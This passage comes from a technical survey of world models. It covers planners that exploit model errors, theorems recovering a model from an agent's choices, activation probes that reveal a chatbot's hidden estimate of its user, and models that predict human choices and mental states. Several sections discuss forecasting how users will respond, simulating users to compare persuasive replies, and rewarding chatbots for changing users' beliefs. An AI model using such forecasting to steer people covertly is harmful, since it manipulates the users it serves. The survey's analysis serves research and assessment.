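Correlations like these could have many causes, so Chen and colleagues also intervened in training. When they rewarded a model for making actions recoverable from real pairs of frames, success on Cube rose from 74% to 84%. When they did the same for the model's predicted transitions, actions became much easier to recover from the predictions, but success reached only 78%. The predictor receives the action as an input, so it can copy the action into its output in a form that doesn't appear in real frames. Both interventions helped about equally on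 two easier tasks, so the evidence for a difference between them comes only from Cube.

The recovery test takes three to five seconds per model, while a planning test takes minutes or hours. Combined with a measure of how well the recovery carries over to predicted transitions, it identified the better of two Cube models in 83% of pairs, and in 99% of pairs whose success rates differed by more than five percentage points. Chen and colleagues tuned the combination on the same task, and without retuning it identified the better model in only 69% of pairs from different families. It is a reasonable way to shorten a list of candidates, but the final choice should be based on a planning test.

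### Remedies and their costs

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Where they disagree, at least some of them are wrong, so the planner can subtract a penalty for disagreement from a route's estimated worth. Suppose five models estimate the short route's chance of success at 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.78. The average is 0.9, so the route still looks worth 7, but the five estimates of its worth have a standard deviation of about 2.2. A penalty of one standard deviation lowers the route's worth to 4.8, and the robot goes around the table. The penalty doesn't catch an error that all the models share, as they may if they learned from the same faulty labels.

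Tian and colleagues' own remedy, the round-trip check, needs only one extra network, which is trained on real frames to infer the action taken between two encoded frames. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner lowers a plan's score if its actions don't match the inferred ones. Their models predict one state for every five actions, and only the sum of the five can be recovered from two states, so the check compares sums. It raised success for all seven combinations that had lost many solved problems. It did not significantly improve those that were already sound, and success fell on some of them.

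| Remedy | Test | Success before | Success after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the search early | Wall, one plan (Tian and colleagues) | 39% | 56% | Trial runs to choose when to stop |
| Ensemble penalty | Same | 39% | 61% | Four more predictors to train and run |
| Round-trip check | Same | 39% | 76% | One small network; 0.2% more planning time |
| Corrected position labels | Same | 39% | 82% | Finding the fault, then more training |
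| Replanning, five-step rollouts | 16 robot-arm tasks (Alrasheed and colleagues) | 23% | 30% | A new observation after every step |
| Replanning, 30-step rollouts | Same | 36% | 52% | The same, with six times the rollout computation |
| Expert subgoals five steps apart | Same, with replanning | 30% | 76% | An expert run of each episode |
| Graph distance | TwoRoom, goals 75 steps away (You and colleagues) | 27% | 95% | A graph built in advance; at most 7% more time per search |

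Short rollouts are the traditional defence against compounding error, but they can lower the success rate. In the robot-arm experiments, replanning with 30-step rollouts succeeded 47% of the time, against 30% with five-step rollouts at the same total computation. Short rollouts also put more weight on the value network. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps and 37% after 100. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that short rollouts often end in states where the value network had no direct training, so its estimates there can be far too high. The paper proposes letting rollouts run long and stopping each one when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold.

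Replanning works best when mistakes are easy to undo. On the Wall task, with the search stopped after 10 rounds, the first plan solved 54% of problems and a second plan brought the total to 88%. A second plan can't do much if the first has caused permanent damage, such as breaking a tray of mugs.

Fresh data, like corrected labels, improves the model itself, and the most useful data comes from the planner's own choices. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) runs the planner's action sequences in a simulator and trains the model on the resulting states. *OPINE-World* (2026), a system for the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, does something similar while it plays. When a prediction fails, it abandons the plan, briefly collects related examples, and repairs its model. In a kitchen, collecting each such example may mean breaking a mug, so it makes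 sense to collect as many as possible in simulation or with plastic cups.

### A checklist

1. Plot the error on unseen recordings against rollout length, up to the longest rollout that the planner will use. The model should clearly beat a forecast that nothing changes.
2. Break the error down by action and situation, and write down how many recordings each figure rests on. Treat a figure based on a handful of recordings as unknown.
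3. Check the score separately from the predictions. Along recorded successes, it should improve as the goal gets closer. If a simulator is available, plan with it in place of the model, and if the failures remain, repair the score or lengthen the rollouts.
4. Run the search for longer than usual and execute the plan after each round. If success falls while the predicted score improves, the planner is exploiting the model.
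5. Compare predicted and actual results for the plans that the planner picks. Results that are consistently worse than predicted are a warning even when the average test error is low.
6. Work out how wrong the model would have to be to change the decision. For the short route the margin was about three percentage points, so a model that could be off by five can't settle the matter, and the robot should take the long way round.
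7. Decide in advance how large a mismatch should make the agent stop, and which actions it may not take on the strength of a prediction alone.
8. Repeat the checks after any change to the goal, the planner or the training data.

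## Finding the world model inside an agent that has no separate one

The checks on that list need a world model that someone can run separately from the agent. A model-free robot has only a policy, and a chatbot is usually a single network that turns one text into another. Either may still have learned a lot about how its surroundings respond to it. An assessor can look for that knowledge in the agent's choices or in the numbers inside its network.

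### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the choices alone can be enough. Their theorem covers agents that receive a goal along with the situation. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is:

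- The goal depth, $n$, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence that the agent can handle.
- The failure rate, $\delta$, is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 achieves it with probability at least 0.4.

Suppose an agent keeps to the failure rate $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $n$. Anyone who can set it goals and watch its first actions can then compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with

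$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most about 0.11 if $n$ is 51 and 0.06 if $n$ is 201. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals its environment to within about 0.11, if that rate holds up to depth 401.

The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If a lift drops the mug with probability 0.01, the error bound for $\delta = 0.2$ and $n = 201$ is 0.011, which is larger than the probability. The agent could meet the theorem's conditions without learning that the mug ever falls.

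### The point where the agent switches

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the kitchen robot practises with a plastic cup. A quick lift gets the cup into the rack with probability 0.9, and otherwise the cup lands on the floor and the robot picks it up. The assessor doesn't know the 0.9 and sets this goal, for some number $k$:

- either beep now, and then get the cup into the rack at most $k$ times in the next ten quick lifts;
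- or flash a light now, and then get it in more than $k$ times.

The robot commits itself with its first action. For $k = 8$, it would succeed more than eight times with probability 0.74, so it should flash. For $k = 9$, it would succeed at most nine times with probability 0.65, so it should beep. The assessor raises $k$ from 0 and notes the value at which the robot switches from flashing to beeping. A perfect robot switches at 9, the median number of successes, which gives the estimate $9/10 = 0.9$. The assessor only needs to see the first action for each $k$, so the robot never has to carry out the lifts.

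An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could still flash at $k = 9$, because its chance of success would be 0.35, more than half of 0.65. It would then switch at 10, giving an estimate of 1. More lifts give a finer estimate. Each lift adds two subgoals and the signal adds one, so ten lifts make a goal of depth 21.

The cup in the example is plastic because the proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can always try again. A smashed mug violates that assumption, and so do many things that happen to people.

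These goals are close to bets on the probability that the assessor wants to know, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes them that way. It isn't very surprising that an agent that wins every bet about ten lifts must know the odds of one. The more important question is whether ordinary tasks require the same knowledge. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. That is a natural choice, but it reveals only which option is more likely to work. To estimate the probability, an assessor needs many such choices, with the odds shifted slightly each time. However, the proof requires only a small set of goals for each transition, and other sets of tasks may work just as well.

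### The test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals up to depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. Extending the goals to depth 600 reduced the error for the most-trained agents only to 0.031. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action about 100 times in each state, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. Most of the remaining error was therefore probably in what the agents had learned.

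All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure worked anyway, because their average failure rate was low.

Although the procedure saw only the agents' actions, the agents were model-based. The test therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to be there, which is weak evidence about model-free agents. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) partly addresses this by recovering the dynamics of several environments from the Q-values of model-free agents, which are the agents' estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. The recovered models were accurate even though the agents had trained on far fewer goals than the paper's guarantees require. The method needs access to the Q-values, and the paper doesn't test it on very large environments.

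### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem in the same paper concerns myopic agents, whose goals must be met immediately after the first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, knowing its policy does not narrow the possible values of any transition probability.

The proof uses a myopic robot that chooses between a quick and a slow lift. It needs to know only which lift is at least as likely to put the cup in the rack. Suppose it always lifts slowly. That choice is optimal in a kitchen where both lifts always work, one where they never work, and one where they work half the time, so we can't tell from the robot's choices which kitchen it is in.

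This result limits what one can infer from a myopic agent's choices, but it doesn't show that the agent is ignorant. A chatbot that aims only at a good next reply may have learned a lot about people from its training text, which matters for anyone who hopes to use short horizons as a safeguard.

### Hidden states and uneven abilities

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which it never does around people. Nayebi explains why the proof fails without this assumption. If the robot can't tell which of several hidden states it is in, its chance of winning a bet is an average over them, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same average.

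Nayebi also proves that the agent in this case needs memory. Suppose the owner who put a mug down by the laptop reaches towards the sink with probability 0.9 after watching the robot move the mug, and with probability 0.1 after looking away. The robot has to bet on where the owner will reach. If its internal state is the same in both scenes, it must bet the same way in both, and when the scenes are equally common, Nayebi's formula gives it an average failure rate of 0.44. Any agent that does better must have an internal state that depends on whether the owner was watching. The argument applies only to distinctions that the agent's tasks test. If no task depends on what the owner believes, the agent doesn't have to keep track of it.

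Other results from 2026 relax different assumptions:

- Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as the failure rate is below 0.5. The proof also covers hidden states, but only if the goals refer to the true states. An agent can then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the hidden world at all.
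- Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the assessor can restart the environment and recreate the same history to question the agent again. An optimal agent then has to encode how its observations will develop. The restarts can be approximate, at the cost of a small error. This suits simulators and recorded chats better than people, who remember the first attempt.
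- Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, attack the assumption of one failure rate for all goals. They prove that an imperfect agent without memory can't keep to any such rate as goals get deeper, and they certify single transitions instead.

Lu and colleagues derive a bound for a single transition that is much tighter than the original theorem's when the agent is reliable. For $P = 0.5$, a failure rate of 0.01 and depth 51, the error is at most about 0.012, compared with 0.10 under the original theorem. But their algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. This is useful for auditing whether a web agent understands a checkout form, but it can't discover how a customer will react to a message, because nobody knows the true probability in that case.

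### Containing a model and using one

The conference version of the paper by Richens and colleagues was titled *General agents need world models*. The later title, which replaces "need" with "contain", fits the proof better. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to work out the transition probabilities, but not that the agent computes forecasts and plans with them. The procedure recovers the true dynamics, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover the agent's beliefs, one has to assume instead that its choices are nearly optimal given those beliefs.

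A predictive state inside an agent may model what happens when that particular agent acts, rather than how the environment responds to any action. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. In their example, an agent gets unreliable readings of a hidden switch that is either on or off. One action resets the switch to a random position and the other leaves it alone. An agent that may leave the switch alone for any length of time can end up with infinitely many degrees of confidence about its position, but one that always resets it after one or two such steps needs only a few.

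Similarly, a robot that always lifts slowly can predict everything that happens to it without knowing what a quick lift would do. The robot wouldn't satisfy Richens and colleagues' definition of a capable agent, but its internal state could look like a world model to someone who tested it only on its usual behaviour.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. The linear readouts that Maes and colleagues used to look for the robot arm's rotation are probes. Unlike the switching procedure, a probe works even if the agent performs badly, so it can find knowledge that the agent fails to use. It requires access to the network and labelled examples of the fact, and a powerful probe may compute the fact itself instead of finding it in the activations.

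The best-known early example is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any depiction of the board. Probes with one hidden layer recovered the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network, so the trained model's activations encoded the board and the result was not just due to the probe. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe read a different board. The model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board, which is evidence that it was using this information.

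Simple linear probes did badly in that study because they tested for which discs were black and which were white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that the model instead records which discs belong to the player about to move, and a linear probe for this works well. A probe can therefore fail because the assessor tested for the wrong variable.

The Othello probes recovered only the present position, not a prediction of what a move would do to it.

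### Plans in a model-free agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues came closer to finding such predictions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent is a model-free recurrent network with no built-in search procedure.

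The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. With these probes, they could often read a whole route from the activations before the agent had moved. The route developed over several rounds of internal computation, extending from the boxes and from the targets, and it changed when part of it turned out to be blocked. When they altered the activations by adding the pattern for a different route, the agent often followed that route instead.

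The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, and this ability appeared in training at about the same time as the readable plans. Together these results are good evidence that a model-free agent can learn to evaluate the consequences of its actions internally. Such plans are unusually easy to find in this network because its layout mirrors the board, with a set of activations for each square. In a chatbot, it is less obvious where to look for a plan to change somebody's mind.

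### Good predictions without a coherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the study of New York taxi directions discussed earlier. Its models almost always proposed legal turns, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection, so by the standards of the early Othello work the models had learned the map.

The researchers then applied two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should identify continuations that are legal from only one of them. The models did badly on these tests. A map reconstructed from the turns proposed by one model contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

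When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of the turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest paths fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random drives did much better. This fits the distinction Baltieri and colleagues draw, because shortest paths cover only a small part of what the streets allow. In the same study, an Othello model trained on random legal games passed the two tests, while one trained on championship games did not.

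### A chatbot's picture of its user

Probes can also recover what a language model has inferred about its user, even if nobody trained it to model people. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for four attributes in the activations of Llama 2 Chat: the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained the probes on simulated conversations, in which they could set the attributes. The probes usually identified all four in conversations that weren't in the training data.

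A probe for education might only be detecting long words, so the researchers intervened here too. They shifted the activations towards a different kind of user without changing the conversation, and the chatbot's answers changed to suit that user. The chatbot had therefore been using an estimate of the user that the user couldn't see. The researchers displayed these estimates beside the chat for 19 volunteers, who could correct them.

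The owner's belief about the mug can change in a moment, unlike age and income, which are fairly stable. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang used short stories in which a character does or doesn't see something change. Linear probes could recover whether the character's belief was true, separately from what the reader knows. Altering the corresponding activations changed how well the models answered questions about the character's beliefs.

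Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, applied probes to transcripts of one party trying to persuade another. The probes detected the listener's personality, the persuader's strategy, and when in the conversation the listener was persuaded. They sometimes did better than asking a language model directly, and they took much less compute to run.

These probes detect a description of the user, or of what has already happened to a listener. A response forecast is stronger because it covers how the same person would react to each of several replies the chatbot might send. A chatbot could represent a user's age accurately and still be wrong about which reply that user would find convincing.

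## Building a model of human behaviour

A chatbot may learn to predict its users as a by-product of training on a lot of text, but a builder who needs dependable predictions can train a human model on purpose. A human model is a world model, or part of one, that predicts what a person will do, believe or feel. Some builders train a network on recorded choices and let it learn the patterns from the data. Others build in mechanisms from psychology, or train the model to predict people's mental states along with their behaviour.

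### Learning from choices

Centaur is the best-known human model trained purely on choices. Binz and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices.

The researchers turned each participant's session into text. In a typical task, the text describes two slot machines, J and F, and then lists the buttons the participant pressed and the points they won. For each press, the model reads the session up to that point and gives each button a probability. Its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the button the participant pressed. The loss is 0.22 if $p$ is 0.8 and 0.69 if $p$ is 0.5.

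Centaur predicted new participants better than Llama did, and better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reproduced Centaur and measured an average loss of 0.524 over 38 tasks, which is equivalent to giving each choice a participant made a probability of about 0.59. They also trained 14 smaller models on the same data. Fine-tuning cut the loss of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528. After the same training, a model more than 20 times as large had a loss only 0.019 lower. Human choices are partly random, so all these models may be close to the best possible score on these experiments.

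### Learning about the person

Centaur learns about a participant only from the session in front of it. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron to use whatever records of a person are available, such as questionnaire answers, essays or social-media posts. Their data covers 288,307 such records and 78 social science experiments. They adapted a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and trained it on three tasks at once:

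- Measuring traits. Chiron estimates 109 traits, such as extraversion and anxiety, from a person's records. It reads the scores directly from the network's activations, as a probe would, and training reduces their squared distance from reference scores, many of which come from the person's own questionnaires.
- Predicting individuals. Chiron receives some of a person's answers or writing and predicts other answers that the researchers held back.
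- Matching populations. Chiron receives the description of an experiment and generates answers for many simulated participants, whose averages and spread should match those of the human group.

For the population task, Ye and colleagues rarely had individual answers, because most publications report only summary statistics. They started with answers generated by language models and changed as few as possible to match the published statistics. These simulated participants resemble the real ones as a group, but none corresponds to a real person.

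Across 29 kinds of questions, Chiron predicted 50.4% of the withheld answers correctly, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its trait estimates correlated at 0.39 with people's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models.

The population results differ more, because general-purpose models produce simulated people who are too alike. Psychologists often measure effect size as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a message raises people's ratings of a product by 0.5 points and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the effect size is 0.5. A model that predicts the same rise but a standard deviation of only 0.2 gives an effect size of 2.5. In experiments that Chiron had not trained on, its average error in effect size was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to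 3.90 for the three general-purpose models.

Chiron also predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 38 of 42 comparisons. It was no better than the other models at predicting whether a result would be statistically significant. Out of 53 tests, it correctly predicted 20 significant results and 14 non-significant ones. The other models correctly predicted 29 to 31 of the significant results but only two to five of the non-significant ones.

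### Groups and individuals

A model can be accurate about a group and poor at predicting its members. Suppose 60 out of 100 customers would accept an offer. A model that gives every customer a 0.6 chance of accepting predicts the total exactly, but it doesn't distinguish the customers who will accept from those who won't. A model that predicts everyone will accept is right about 60 individuals but overestimates the total by 40.

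Chiron's results show the same gap. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.87 with the human ones, but it got only half of the individual answers right. On four questionnaires not included in its prediction training, it got 39.1% right, against 37.0% for the best other model. An agent predicting how a particular customer will answer a new kind of question gains little from using Chiron instead of a general-purpose chatbot.

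*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) tested whether a language model could simulate particular people. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the model one person's transcript at a time, and had it answer survey questions as that person. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided the model's accuracy for each person by the share of answers that person repeated when they retook the survey two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, this ratio averaged 0.85. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a ratio of 0.85 means that the model gets 68% of their original answers right. When the model had only demographic facts about each person, the ratio was still about 0.71, so much of the accuracy came from knowing what similar people tend to say.

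Later researchers built "digital twins" from long questionnaires instead of interviews. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared twins with their human counterparts in 19 new studies and found that the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was only about 0.2 on average. Correlation is a harder test than counting matches, because a twin can match many answers just by giving the most common one. The detailed personal data helped the twins predict how people differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

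There is much weaker evidence that models can be accurate about individuals than about groups. A model that is accurate about groups is enough for a shop that sends every customer the same message, but an agent that chooses its words for one customer needs a model that is accurate about that person.

### Whether Centaur models the mind

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur predicts choices without modelling the mind that makes them. They report that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven. A model of human memory should have the same limits as human memory. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that matching behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism behind it, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same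 choices.

Centaur's developers have partly accepted this, but they argue that an accurate predictor can help psychologists find better theories even if it isn't a theory itself. When Centaur correctly predicts choices that an interpretable model gets wrong, those choices have a pattern that the interpretable model is missing. Binz and colleagues used such choices to refine an interpretable model of one task until it predicted about as well as Centaur, according to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026).

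Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Someone who has pressed J five times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can use this pattern without any information about slot machines. Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when given only the participant's past choices, and Liu and Ding (2025) found the same when they removed the task instructions. Each study covered only four experiments.

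Oh and Gobet ran a broader test of eight of their own Centaur-style models, using 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained as they removed information. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of that advantage. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than random guessing, and they did worse still with past choices alone.

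Past choices are therefore not enough for these models, at least on average. But the test probably overstates how much the missing details matter. A model that recognised how little it knew could give every button the same probability and do as well as random guessing. The models did worse than that, which suggests that the unfamiliar text misled them. Removing the instructions had only a small effect, which suggests that the models work out the task mostly from earlier trials. This also supports part of the criticism, because relying on earlier trials could be a serious weakness in a new situation, where there are none.

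### Building in psychological principles

Two of Centaur's developers, Binz and Schulz, have since built CORE (COntextual Retrieval and Encoding), a model whose parts come from psychology. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), they describe existing large predictive models, including Centaur, as "black-box engines".

CORE reads the text of a session as a sequence of phonemes, the sounds that make up speech, and represents each one as a list of 128 numbers, $x_t$. It has six layers of memory. Leaving out some details, each layer works as follows:

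$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{prediction error:} \quad & v_t = x_t - H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t)\,k_t \\
\text{storage:} \quad & H_t = H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t) + \mathrm{diag}(\beta_t)\,v_t k_t^{\top} \\
\text{retrieval:} \quad & y_t = H_t\,q_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The table of numbers $H_t$ is the memory. The layer stores information under a key, $k_t$, and uses a query, $q_t$, to retrieve whatever it stored under similar keys. The forgetting factor, $\alpha_t$, controls how much of the old memory remains, and the learning rate, $\beta_t$, controls how strongly the layer stores new information. The layer computes all four from its current input, so what it stores, retrieves and forgets depends on the context.

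In a version with single numbers, suppose the memory predicts that machine J will give 4 points, but J gives 10. The prediction error is 6. If the learning rate is 0.5 and nothing is forgotten, the prediction rises by $0.5 \times 6 = 3$, to 7. If J had given 4 points, the memory would not have changed. This learning rule comes from a theory of conditioning published in 1972.

Each layer adds what it retrieves to its input and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer's output determines the probability of each button. CORE has 452,608 parameters, and Centaur has about 150,000 times as many. Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments, which took about 24 hours on one graphics chip.

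They then tested it on 597,873 choices from sessions they had held back. CORE's score converts to a typical probability of 0.64 for the button that the participant pressed, and Centaur's converts to 0.52. CORE did better in 47 of the 62 studies. This is impressive for such a small model, but the comparison favours CORE because it had trained on other participants in the same experiments. The new collection is different from Psych-101, and Binz and Schulz don't report retraining Centaur on it.

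A fairer comparison is with a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, of similar dimensions and trained on the same sessions. It scored 0.58 and did worse than CORE in every study. The Transformer read word fragments instead of phonemes, but when Binz and Schulz gave CORE word fragments too, its lead shrank by only about a tenth.

They also removed CORE's other components one at a time, the kind of comparison Shah and colleagues recommend for finding which mechanisms matter. Using a single layer worsened predictions by far the most, followed by removing forgetting. Storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors made the least difference. These results show that the components help this model predict choices, but not that human memory works the same way.

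Binz and Schulz also ran the experiments with CORE as a simulated participant and checked for 67 effects reported in the original studies. CORE reproduced 50, including all 11 on how people explore unfamiliar options, but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgment. It missed the effect of wording on choices in moral dilemmas, and the way an inferior third option can lead shoppers to favour quality over price. Binz and Schulz suggest that many of the language and social tasks rely on knowledge from outside the laboratory, which CORE lacks because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. A persuasive agent would need to predict these effects, so CORE would be a poor choice for building one.

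### Tracking physical and mental states together

Neither Centaur nor CORE outputs what a person believes. Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, make mental states part of the world model. In one of their examples, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away, which is the same problem as that of the kitchen robot's owner. Their state combines the physical scene, $x$, with a mental part, $b$, which covers people's beliefs, goals, emotions and social obligations. They also divide each action into a physical part and a meaning, because the words "leave now" can be an order or a joke. In the notation of the kitchen example, their transition function is

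$$p(x', b' \mid x, b, a) = p(x' \mid x, b, a_{\text{phys}})\; p(b' \mid x, b, a_{\text{phys}}, a_{\text{meaning}})$$

The physical result doesn't depend directly on the meaning, because an intention has no physical effect until somebody speaks or acts. The formula can go wrong when the physical result is uncertain. Suppose lifting the mug breaks it with probability 0.1 while the owner watches. The owner should believe the mug is broken if it breaks and intact if it doesn't. But the formula multiplies the separate probabilities that the mug breaks and that the owner believes it is intact, which gives a $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ chance of both.

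Fei and Zhao tested the approach with a system called MENTIS, which needs no training. It uses a language model to predict which of six actions a character will take:

1. Turn the story into a list of physical facts and mental states.
2. Work out which of these the character can see, hear or infer.
3. Split each of the six actions into its physical part and its meaning.
4. Predict how each action would change the physical scene and everyone's mental states.
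5. Score each result for physical plausibility, consistency with the character's mental state, and social appropriateness. Choose the action with the highest total.

The test set has 448 scenes that the researchers built from text, images and video. The table gives average scores out of 100 for eight language models.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| See the six actions but not the story | 31.3 |
| Answer directly | 63.3 |
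| Reason step by step, then answer | 74.6 |
| List physical and mental states, then answer | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS, with physical and mental changes predicted independently | 81.5 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

Removing the mental states lowers MENTIS's score by 12.1 points. Some of that drop probably comes from forcing the system to ignore the story's information about its characters. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning can use this information without listing it, and it scores almost as well as MENTIS without mental states. Simulating the results of each action adds a smaller gain of 5.3 points over just listing the states, and it requires many more calls to the language model.

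To find the remaining errors, Fei and Zhao replaced the output of one stage at a time with the correct version from their annotations. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model, the full system scored 90.7. Correct predictions of how each action changes the scene and the people in it added 3.5 points, the largest gain, so this stage is the weakest. It is also the stage that matters most for forecasting a person's response. A correct starting state added 2.8 points, and a correct account of what the character can observe added 1.7. Skipping the third step and using the original description of each action added 0.7.

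These scores measure agreement with the researchers' intended answers, not with what real people did. For example, scoring actions for social appropriateness helps to predict what a polite character will do in a constructed story, but it may help less with real people, who are sometimes rude.

Video generators also have trouble with mental states. *MindWorldBench* (2026) gave image-to-video models the same starting picture with different descriptions of a character's mental state. The models were generally better at keeping the visible scene consistent than at generating the action that fitted the character's mental state.

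### Following a user's mind through a conversation

*Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to simulate the user of a chatbot. At each turn, the model predicts the user's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and next message. For example, when a chatbot asks for a donation, the user might believe that the charity wastes money, want to help children, intend to give nothing and feel irritated.

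The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 14 billion parameters on 150,454 user messages from everyday conversations, emotional support, appeals for charity and product recommendations. The conversations had no labels for the users' mental states, so an annotation pipeline summarised how each user's mind changed over the whole conversation, then assigned states to individual messages. When people checked the labels, recall was 0.79 and precision was 0.77, so roughly a fifth of the states were missing and nearly a quarter of the labels were wrong.

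The Cognitive World Model predicted the labelled emotion in 77.6% of cases, compared with 36.4% for GPT-5.5. Its predictions of beliefs and desires were also much closer to the labels. Much of this advantage may come from learning how the pipeline assigns labels, since GPT-5.5 had no such training. For intentions, the similarity to the labels was only 0.458, compared with 0.442 for GPT-5.5, although the paper also gives a figure of 0.554 for the same model. More than 90% of the messages had no intention label, so the model had few examples of the mental state most closely tied to what a person does next.

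To test whether predicting mental states helps, Ma and colleagues trained the same language model to predict only the messages. Its messages overlapped slightly more with the real wording, scoring 0.427 compared with 0.417 for the full model. But another language model rated how well the predicted messages matched the real ones on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the full model 3.32 and the message-only model 1.13. The two measures rank the models differently, so it is unclear how much predicting mental states improves predictions of what users say. The message-only model named the right emotion in 12.2% of cases, and Ma and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn mental states from messages alone. This doesn't follow, because they never trained that model to report emotions. It may still represent them internally, and a probe on its activations would be a better test.

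Explicit mental states make a model easier to inspect. A builder can see that a simulated user refused to donate because of a false belief about the charity and check whether real users hold that belief. But Ma and colleagues also suggest using the predicted states as a training signal for chatbots, which would reward a chatbot for changing what its users believe and want.

An agent can also use a simulated user to compare several replies before it sends one. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), a simulator called Cog-Sim can return to the same point in a conversation, with the user's mental state restored, and try a different reply, which is impossible with real people. But the simulator updates a user's beliefs only when a classifier labels the reply as an attempt to influence them. If the classifier labels a leading question as a request for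 information, the simulated user's beliefs stay the same, while a real user's might change.

### Situations that nobody has tried

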